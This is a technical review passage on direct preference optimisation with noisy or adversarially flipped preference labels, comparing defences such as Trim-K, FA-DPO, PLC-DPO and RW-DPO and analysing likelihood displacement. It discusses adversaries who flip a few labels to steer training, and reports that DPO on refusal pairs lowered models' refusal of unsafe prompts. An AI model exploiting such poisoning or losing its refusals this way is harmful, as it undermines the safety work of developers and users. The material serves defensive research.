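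Im and Li's remark is much closer to the truth for their own artificial embeddings. Suppose there are 512 dimensions, γ = 1/2 and 120° between the means, and the flips fall on the 30% of embeddings that lean furthest in some direction perpendicular to both means (for No prompts, in the opposite direction). The first boundary turns by about 20°, but its error rate, apart from sampling error, is still only a few in a million, because embeddings in their model vary too little along any single direction for the flips to do much harm. Embeddings that vary mostly along a few directions would be closer to the two-feature example.

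Labels can also be less reliable near the boundary without changing its direction. Suppose quality is ±0.2 for half the pairs and ±1 for the rest, and labellers get 45% of the close pairs and 15% of the clear ones wrong, regardless of length. The overall flip rate is again 30%. The first step gives length no weight, because errors are equally common whether the better response is longer or shorter. It gives quality a weight of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for uniform flips, because most of the wrong labels are on pairs that contribute little to the step.

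The ω noise model has this symmetry too. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* cites a classical result that extends the point to full training. If the features scatter equally in all directions and the labels depend only on the features' position along the true direction, a logistic fit to unlimited data recovers that direction.

### Flips chosen by an adversary

An adversary who chooses which labels to flip may need to flip very few. In the better separated of Im and Li's two personas, an excess of five Yes labels among 900 was enough for the shared part of the embeddings to dominate the first step of plain gradient descent. If the labels were initially balanced, changing three from No to Yes would create an excess of six.

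Im and Li briefly consider an adversary who can flip up to N^c of the N labels, where c is below 1. They expect the bound on the risk to rise by an amount that depends on the variance or geometry of the data, but they don't derive it. Because c is below 1, the largest share of labels the adversary can flip shrinks as the dataset grows. With c = 0.8, the adversary can flip 16% of 10,000 labels but only 6% of a million.

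*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves worst-case bounds for any set of at most K flipped labels, assuming a log-linear policy. Let v be the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The pair's DPO gradient is −β(1 − σ(z))v with the correct label and βσ(z)v with the flipped label, so flipping the label changes the gradient by βv, whatever the current parameters. A defender can therefore calculate the size of this change, β times the length of v, for every pair before training and without knowing which labels are wrong.

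Their method, Trim-K, drops the K pairs with the largest impact and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. For Trim-K, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

B + Kδ/(N − K).

B is the bias that dropping K pairs introduces even if every label is correct, and δ is the largest impact among the remaining pairs. If the parameters stay in a bounded region where the loss has curvature of at least μ, their distance from the clean-DPO parameters is always at most this amount divided by μ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance.

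These bounds don't show that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. Let S be the sum of the K largest impacts. Yang and colleagues prove that B is at most (Kδ + S)/N, but flips can move the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, so the explicit bound for trimming is always larger. Trimming can help only if B is much smaller than its bound, which happens when the dropped pairs and the remaining ones give similar gradients. Yang and colleagues note that the methods can't be ranked from their theorem.

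The bound on the policies is also very loose. With β = 1 and 384 features, as in their main experiment, μ is at most about 0.003 if the features vary in every direction. The bound would then allow a divergence of more than 700 for a gradient error of 0.1.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 labels from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, yet the measured divergences were below 0.2. When they flipped the pairs with the largest impact, the divergence from clean DPO was 0.155 for ordinary DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack favours the defence, because Trim-K drops exactly the pairs that were attacked. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen policy, they added a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. The divergence was 0.118 with trimming and the penalty, and 0.130 with the penalty alone.

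The defender also has to choose K. The guarantee no longer holds if K is below the true number of flips, but setting K too high makes the method discard useful pairs. At smaller attack budgets, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

### How much one label can reveal

Trim-K limits the damage from wrong labels without identifying them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* derives a limit on detecting a wrong label when a pair has only one label. Suppose we know the true margin d, so that careful labellers choose the better response with probability σ(|d|). Someone may then have flipped the label, and we give this a prior probability of 1/2.

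The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the sign of d. This rule fails in two situations:

- Nobody flipped the label, but the careful labeller happened to choose the worse response. This has probability σ(−|d|).
- Someone did flip the label, but the careful labeller had chosen the worse response, so the flipped label looks correct. This also has probability σ(−|d|).

The error is therefore 1/(1 + e^|d|) in either case, which is 27% at a margin of 1, 5% at a margin of 3 and 0.012% at a margin of 9. Among 10,000 pairs with a margin of 9, the rule makes about 1.2 mistakes on average. Recovering every flip therefore requires margins of about log 10,000, or 9.2, and a 95% chance of no mistakes requires about 12. At a margin of 9, careful labellers would choose the worse response about once in 8,100 comparisons. If a fixed share of pairs has margins below some constant, the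 probability of finding every flip approaches zero as the dataset grows.

When flips are less common, always trusting the label can be more accurate. This policy is wrong with probability ε, the flip rate, so the lowest possible error is the smaller of ε and 1/(1 + e^|d|). With ε = 0.2, trusting every label is more accurate unless the margin exceeds 1.39. At a margin of 1, only 40% of the labels that contradict the true preference are flips, and the rest come from ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness. At a margin of 2.94, where careful labellers agree 95% of the time, 83% of the contradictory labels are flips.

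Collecting more labels for each pair helps if the labellers' errors are independent. In the case with 95% agreement and 20% flips, a single label favours the worse response 23% of the time, a majority of three labellers 13%, and a majority of five 8%. More labels don't help if the labellers share a bias. In the length example, a single labeller is wrong on 60% of the conflicting pairs, and a majority of five is wrong on 68%.

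### Predicting flips from features of the pair

The method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), predicts a flip probability for each pair. If the model gives the observed label a probability p = σ(z), and the flip probability is ε(x), the loss is

−log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)].

This is the exact loss for noisy labels, with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts the flip rate ε(x) from six features: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities, and of the rewards implied by the model. None of the features depends on which response the labeller chose. Training begins with a warm-up for the flip model, then alternates between updating it and the language model.

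Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct, according to the current models:

c = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

FA-DPO's gradient weight simplifies to c − p, whereas DPO's is 1 − p. A negative weight moves the model towards the response the labeller rejected.

| Margin in favour of the label | DPO | FA-DPO, ε = 0.2 | FA-DPO, ε = 0.5 | FA-DPO, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.04 |
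| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.12 |

Two theorems support the method. The first shows that the loss has the same optimum on noisy data as DPO has on clean data, provided the flip probabilities are correct. The second shows that gradient descent finds the right flip model, provided the preference probabilities are correct. When both are unknown, the labels may not be enough to determine them. In the length example, 60% of labels on conflicting pairs favour the longer response. This would happen if the true preference was always for the longer response and 40% of labels were flipped, or if it was always for the better response and 60% were flipped.

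In the experiments, a randomly initialised logistic model of the same kind of features determined which labels were flipped. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1B on clean test pairs from HH_Golden.

| Share flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| rDPO | 96.8% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

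Once 10% of labels are flipped, DPO's accuracy falls by at least a point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels, without the plateau that Im and Li predict for random flips. We would expect this if the model learned to reverse its preference on the same kinds of pairs that the noise model had flipped.

FA-DPO's strong results came on a favourable test, because its flip model had the right form for this noise. The match was less exact in these runs because the model used only the length features. UltraFeedback without added flips is a harder test, since any errors there are natural. FA-DPO raised accuracy on it from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate against the initial model was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

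### Using the model's own margins

Most other methods treat a label as suspicious when the language model contradicts it. They differ in what they do with such a pair:

- ROPO alternates between training and filtering. It gives uncertain pairs less weight and can discard a pair, but it never reverses a label.
- Dr. DPO, Im and Li's example of a noise-aware method, uses distributionally robust optimisation to guard against errors in the observed data. In effect, it gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.
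- Hölder-DPO uses a loss under which a pair's influence shrinks again once the model contradicts the label strongly enough. Its authors also use it to locate wrong labels.
- *RE-PO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it to reweight the loss, then repeats both steps. With perfect calibration and unlimited data, it recovers each annotator's true reliability. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions, by up to 7%.

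PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, uses the standardised margin to compute separate scores for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. It uses these scores to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages large margins in either direction. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and corrections remain weak for pairs that are not clearly classified.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO, and the next best method, rDPO, had 55.5%. With 30% of labels flipped at random, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 61.9% on the Vicuna benchmark against DPO trained on clean labels, compared with 56.9% for ROPO, 38.8% for RE-PO and 33.8% for Dr. DPO. Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so each of these four win rates has a sampling error of about five percentage points.

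All these methods can reinforce the model's own mistakes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be unreliable when the model and its reference share systematic errors. In the length example, the model's ranking conflicts with the labels that favour the better but shorter response, so these methods would weaken or reverse those correct labels.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* proves that an ideal procedure can find weights that restore the clean optimum, if it can check them against clean labels. If careful labellers prefer the better response 95% of the time and 60% of labels are then flipped, a label for the better response would have to count about 27 times as much as a label for the other one. The practical version of the method replaces the clean labels with a check that the model's preference stays the same after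 the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. A model that always favours the longer response would pass this check.

### Reliability weights

RW-DPO, from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the observed label to wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). This is FA-DPO's formula with w in place of 1 − ε(x), but RW-DPO estimates w separately for each pair instead of predicting it from features. At w = 1 the pair has its normal DPO gradient, at w = 1/2 it has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is treated as reversed.

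With so many free weights, the model could explain away any label. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty on u = −log w, which is zero for a fully trusted label. The penalty rises with slope λ at first, flattens gradually and stays constant once w falls below a level w_sat. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, with every weight at 1.
2. Divide each margin in favour of the label by a robust estimate of the margins' spread. Call the result s.
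3. Leave the weight at 1 if s is at least −c, where c is a chosen cut-off and λ = e^c − 1. If s is lower, reduce the weight according to a formula that balances the penalty against the fit.
4. Continue DPO training with the new weights, and return to step 2.

Because the penalty flattens, each reduction in a pair's weight lowers the penalty for reducing it further. For c = 1 and a pair whose s stays at −3, successive updates with w_sat = 0.3 lower the weight to 0.67, 0.56 and 0.50, and the seventh sets it to 0. With w_sat = 0.005, the penalty flattens so slowly that the weight settles at 0.64. The choice of w_sat therefore determines whether RW-DPO can reverse labels or only weaken them.

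PLC-DPO also subtracts the average margin before it standardises, so a pair can look suspicious even when the model agrees with its label. In RW-DPO, which doesn't subtract the average, a negative s always means that the model disagrees with the label.

The paper proves that the method is consistent in a linear model, where pair i has a true margin of κ(φ_i · ϑ). Here φ_i is the pair's feature vector, ϑ is the true direction with length 1, and κ is the strength of the preferences. The theorem assumes the following:

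- The pairs are independent, and the features are bounded and fixed in number.
- κ grows faster than log n, where n is the number of pairs.
- Few pairs lie near the true boundary, and turning the boundary by some angle misorders at least a proportional share of pairs.
- Each label is either fully reliable or reversed, so its true weight w_i* is 1 or 0. The reversals may depend on the features.
- The direction of the initial DPO fit approaches ϑ as n grows.
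- The cut-off c shrinks to zero as n grows.

For any fixed number of rounds k, both of these errors then approach zero in probability:

- the angle between the fitted direction θ^(k) and ϑ
- the average weight error, (1/n) Σ |w_i^(k) − w_i*|

If reversed labels make up a constant share of the data, strictly between zero and one, then the share of reversals that the method misses and the share of correct labels that it flags also approach zero.

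The assumption about κ avoids the detection limit by requiring nearly all margins to be large. Labellers would have to become almost unanimous on nearly every pair as the dataset grew, but real labellers don't. The assumption about the initial fit excludes the length example. The paper gives a similar case, in which the labels are wrong exactly where the true boundary and some other boundary disagree. Those labels fit the other boundary perfectly, so DPO learns that boundary and RW-DPO stays close to it.

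The theorem also doesn't show that repeated rounds improve the direction, because its bound on the angle grows at least 3.4-fold in each round.

In simulations with linear models, random flips and Gaussian features, the robust methods mainly corrected the size of the margins, not the direction. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature and the features were skewed, the average error in direction was 33.9° for DPO, 32.4° for RW-DPO and 8.8° for a model trained on the correct labels. RW-DPO had the lowest error of any method not trained on the correct labels, but it closed only about 6% of the gap between DPO and the model that was. Every method in this comparison could use clean labels for 20% of the pairs to tune its settings.

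RW-DPO was much better at finding flips when they occurred only on pairs with true margins of at least 3.5. It flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. An older method that discards the worst-fitting pairs did about equally well, with rates of 94% and 0.4%.

### A test on UltraFeedback

The same paper, from October 2026, tested RW-DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. Each model trained for two epochs with 0–30% of the labels flipped at random, and cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate. A reward model compared each model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

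| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO showed no decline up to a flip rate of 30%. RW-DPO's apparent rise is not reliable, because its runs at 30% had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

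These two methods' success probably did not come from finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct labels, and at least half of its flags were wrong. An observer who knew the true margins, and faced a margin of 2 on every pair, could catch 88% of flips while wrongly flagging about the same share of correct labels as RW-DPO. The share of RW-DPO's flags that were correct rose from 17–42% after one epoch, depending on the flip rate, to 24–50% after two.

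PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO's win rates without concentrating on the flipped pairs. It placed about 11% of its total weight on reversed labels, and the flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of that weight. In a separate diagnostic by Cho and colleagues with 20% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO was better at distinguishing corrupted pairs, giving a corrupted pair a higher flip score than an uncorrupted one 73% of the time. Both methods also beat DPO on data without added flips, perhaps because they corrected natural errors in UltraFeedback or because they improve training in some way unrelated to wrong labels.

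RW-DPO was run with settings that its theory does not cover. With c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005, no weight could fall below 0.54, so the method could never reverse a label. At that weight, a pair with a margin near zero keeps 8% of its normal gradient, which is close to discarding the pair. Both RW-DPO and PLC-DPO ranked clean preference pairs slightly less accurately than DPO, even though the judge preferred their responses to DPO's.

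## From ranking pairs correctly to writing better responses

The RW-DPO and PLC-DPO models ranked pairs less accurately than a model trained with DPO but wrote better responses. This is possible because population risk depends only on how a model ranks two supplied responses, while what it writes depends on the probabilities it gives to all possible responses.

### When the worse response stays more probable

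Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, which is plausible for responses of about a hundred tokens. Training with β = 0.1 moves these values to −118 and −108. The log-ratio of preferred to rejected has grown by 10, so the reward margin is 1 and the pair counts as correctly ranked. But the rejected response is still e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the preferred one.

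Chen and colleagues prove that the preferred response becomes as likely as the rejected one exactly when the pair's DPO loss falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. Here c is 20, so the loss would have to fall from 0.69 to 0.13. At a margin of 1, the loss is still 0.31.

Label flips shrink the margins to which DPO and IPO converge, which makes such a gap harder to close even if the population risk stays at zero. The table shows the largest gap each loss can close with β = 0.1 and unlimited labels, assuming careful labellers all agree before any labels are flipped.

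| Loss | Clean labels | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| IPO | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| SLiC | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In practice, DPO corrects few of the reference model's ranking errors. In Chen and colleagues' five-pass run on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when the loss on held-out data was lowest. Publicly available chat models also ranked poorly. On one standard dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred response the higher probability for only 42% of pairs, partly because preferred responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the total probability. Adjusting for length raised this to 54%, still far below the 98% that Chen and colleagues calculate for perfect training at a typical β.

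*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect training leaves the worse response more probable whenever the reference model's gap c is larger than the true reward gap divided by β. In the example, the true reward gap would have to exceed 2 for the better response to become more probable, so labellers would have to prefer it more than 88% of the time. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when c is too large. That conclusion seems wrong for unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, because DPO's margin then converges to the true reward gap, which is also the margin of the best RLHF policy, so both methods leave the worse response more probable.

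As a remedy, the paper proposes requiring a larger margin on each pair. With this change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user queries, compared with 28.9% for DPO, 26.9% for IPO, 22.9% for the original SLiC and 19.2% before preference training. The three standard losses produced responses of noticeably different quality, although all GPO losses initially update the model in the same direction.

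A model that ranks responses correctly by probability does not necessarily write good ones either. Chen and colleagues found that, during a single pass of DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still declining. This gives some support to a theory of short training, since ranking accuracy was a better guide to the quality of the model's output early in training. The evidence comes from one dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

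### How both responses become less likely

A response with a log-probability of −100 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the model will almost never write either response in the pair word for word. Training on the pair therefore affects what the model writes mainly by changing the probabilities of other responses. When both responses in the pair become less probable, the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

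When responses are sampled from the reference model, their average log-probability falls as soon as the trained model differs from it, because the average change equals −KL(π_ref‖π_θ). Rejected responses must therefore lose at least as much log-probability, on average, as preferred responses gain. Preferred responses often become less probable too, although this result does not require it.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they call the effect likelihood displacement. They used the same persona data as Im and Li, but with a wider choice of one-word answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the probability of the preferred answer fell during training, averaged over ten prompts.

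| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Before DPO | Lowest point | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | other spellings of No; Yes |

In the first row the displacement is harmless, because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other two rows, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. The margin on the training pair was positive in every case, so a test based on margins would not have detected the problem. IPO gave similar results.

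In Im and Li's theory, the preferred token cannot become less probable when there is only one prompt and training changes only the last layer, because training raises that token's score, lowers the rejected token's score and leaves all other scores unchanged. Displacement arises when training also moves the prompt's embedding. Razin and colleagues show that a third token's score then rises or falls according to the dot product of two vectors: the token's own row in the last layer, and the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row.

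A simple example shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Suppose training moves the embedding along one direction, in which the last layer's rows have coordinates −1.5 for Never, −1 for No and 1 for Yes. A step along this direction changes each token's score by the step length times the token's coordinate. To raise No relative to Never, training must move the embedding in the positive direction, which also raises the score of Yes. If the model starts with 85% on No, 10% on Yes and 5% on Never, a step of length 2 changes these to 13%, 86% and 0.3%. The odds of No against Never have grown from 17 to 46, but the model now usually answers Yes.

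Razin and colleagues found the same problem with full responses. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, using pairs of each model's own responses. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so DPO often made one refusal less probable to favour another.

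To find the pairs responsible, they add up the embeddings at every position of the preferred response to get a vector H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. They then score the pair by

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. On UltraFeedback, the score correctly ranked subsets of 512 pairs by the size of this fall, whereas a measure based on shared wording did not. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that rewards the preferred response's probability also prevented refusal rates from falling, but raised them less.

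Likelihood displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) followed it over a very long run, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Epoch | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
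|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The average log-probability of the preferred responses had fallen by 33 by epoch 100, although the margins grew throughout. Ordinary preference-training runs are far shorter, and Razin and colleagues note that such displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models.

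Displacement can happen with correct labels, but wrong labels can add to it. Razin and colleagues prove that additional training pairs lower a preferred response's probability more when that response is the rejected one for other prompts. A flipped label on a similar prompt has this effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also connects displacement with "noisy" pairs, but uses the word for pairs whose responses are similar under the model, so their labels may well be correct.

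### Responses of many tokens

For one-word responses, two fixed numbers determine how one pair affects another: the overlap between their responses and the similarity of their prompts. Im and Li worked out the corresponding equation for longer responses in their 2024 paper on DPO. They split a response's reward into a sum over its tokens, each contributing β times the change in its log-probability. For one token y at a position with embedding g*, the reward r changes at the rate

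τ dr/dt = (β²/N) Σ_i σ(−z_i) Σ_j [C_w A_w − C_l A_l].

The sums run over training pairs i and token positions j. C_w is the dot product of g* with the embedding at position j of the preferred response, and C_l is the same for the rejected response. Each factor A combines three terms:

A = (token co-occurrence) − (probability) + (output distribution).

- **Token co-occurrence** is 1 if y is the same token as the one at the training position, and 0 otherwise.
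- **Probability** is the model's probability of y at the training position plus its probability of the training token at the new position.
- **Output distribution** is the dot product of the model's two next-token distributions, which is large when the model makes confident and similar predictions at both positions.

The paper defines the probability term as a difference, but the derivation gives a sum. If the model already predicts a token with certainty at both positions, nothing should change. The sum gives A = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, which is consistent with this, but the difference gives A = 2, which would push a probability of 1 even higher.

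For one-word responses, the probability and output-distribution terms cancel out of the margin because both responses follow the same prompt and therefore share an embedding. In longer responses, the embeddings differ after the first token where the responses diverge, so the terms remain. These terms change with the model's predictions, so the influence of one pair on another is no longer constant, even if training leaves the embeddings fixed.

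Long responses also involve far more interactions between tokens. If every response has 100 tokens, the effect of one training pair on one new pair is a sum of 40,000 terms, some positive and some negative. Common words appear in both preferred and rejected responses, so they contribute terms of both signs. A guarantee would require proving that the sum has the right sign for almost every new pair. Im and Li prove this for the responses Yes and No by assuming that the prompts form two clusters. They have no comparable description of long responses, and they call a strong guarantee for them "highly non-trivial".

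Part of the noise analysis still applies to responses of any length. Every margin starts at zero, and a flipped label reverses its pair's contribution to the first step, so random flips multiply the average first step by 1 − 2ε. The analysis lacks a measure of how consistently the contributions of different pairs point in a useful direction.

There still appears to be no guarantee for DPO, IPO or SLiC that covers both long responses and a limited number of training steps. Two papers from February 2026 made progress on related questions. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a model that writes one token at a time can represent any reward defined on partial responses. The proof does not cover what the model learns from a finite dataset. Barla and colleagues prove a token-level upper bound on the reward lost by their ensemble method. The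 bound depends on the estimation error and how well the data cover the best policy's responses, but it does not apply to ordinary DPO or follow the training steps.

### Label noise and win rate

No theorem covers long responses, so the evidence on how label noise affects writing comes from experiments. Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurement in 2024. They fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels.

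They then added one of three types of noise before training with DPO: random flips, uncertain judgements or Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's reward to imitate an inaccurate reward model. They used the same 11-billion-parameter model to judge the trained model's responses against those of the model before DPO. The experiment therefore had a precise standard of correctness, but it did not test whether people would prefer the responses.

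When the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above one half at 45% noise, which helps explain why developers can benefit from very noisy labels. It dropped below one half at 50% noise, where the labels carry no information.

Stronger regularisation did not help. A larger β did not reduce the harm and sometimes increased it, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) clearly lowered the win rate. The result for β fits the theory of the first step, where β changes the speed of training but not its direction.

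Filtering worked better for some types of noise. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the reward model was confident, meaning that the reward gap implied a high probability for the better response. A threshold of 80% removed more than half the pairs but consistently improved results under uncertain judgements and Gaussian noise, because those errors were concentrated in close pairs. It did not help against random flips, which are equally common at every level of confidence. A threshold of 99% left too little data and lowered performance for all three types of noise.

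The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels. Developers don't have such a model, and if they did, they could correct every label instead of discarding half the data. A real filter would have to rely on a less accurate estimate of confidence.

### What the shape of the curve can tell us

The win rate falls slowly at first and then steeply as the flip rate nears one half, similar to the curve Im and Li predict for ranking accuracy. DPO's win rate in the later UltraFeedback test also fell faster at higher flip rates.

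But a much simpler account produces the same shape. Suppose training raises the average quality of responses in proportion to the remaining signal, 1 − 2ε, and individual responses scatter around that average in a bell curve. The win rate is then Φ(k(1 − 2ε)), where k measures the improvement from clean labels relative to the scatter. With k = 3, chosen to match the reported declines, the win rates are:

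| Noise rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96.4% | 88.5% | 72.6% | 50% |

The drop is less than ten points at each of the first three steps and 23 points at the last. This formula doesn't require clustered embeddings or short training, and it could equally describe a fully trained model, since flips also multiply IPO's final margins by 1 − 2ε. Any measure that levels off when the signal is strong will give a similar curve, so the matching shape is weak evidence for Im and Li's mechanism.

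The two curves also differ at a noise rate of 50%. Im and Li's symmetry argument gives a ranking accuracy of exactly 50% there, but it does not apply to win rate. Training on random labels moves the model in an arbitrary direction, which is more likely to worsen its responses than to improve them. This may be why the measured win rate fell below 50%.

A better test would change the amount of data. In Im and Li's theory, the number of pairs N and the flip rate ε matter mainly through N(1 − 2ε)². If performance begins to fall at a flip rate of 30% with some number of pairs, it should begin to fall at about 40% with four times as many. A test could also compare datasets that have different separation but the same number of pairs. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data only by filtering, which also changed the noise rate and the difficulty of the pairs.

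### More comparisons with noisy labels

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, did vary the number of comparisons. It starts from a bound on how much any method can improve the average reward:

improvement ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest allowed KL divergence from the reference model, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound is the same for clean and Bradley-Terry labels. The paper also constructs a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound, although noisier labels make the constant worse.

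To test the predicted dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. With clean labels and the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the improvement. With Bradley-Terry labels, 33.6% of which were wrong, it explained 95.1%. For a reward model three times as large, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%.

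This robustness is less surprising because √(log M) changes very slowly. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, the factor (1 − 2ε)² makes 300,000 comparisons equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones, but √(log M) falls by only 9%. Similar formulas were also hard to tell apart using the noisy data. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted marginally better.

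The researchers left human labels and the training of language models to future work. Their procedure only selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already written. The trend may therefore not hold for DPO, which can shift probability to responses that nobody has compared.
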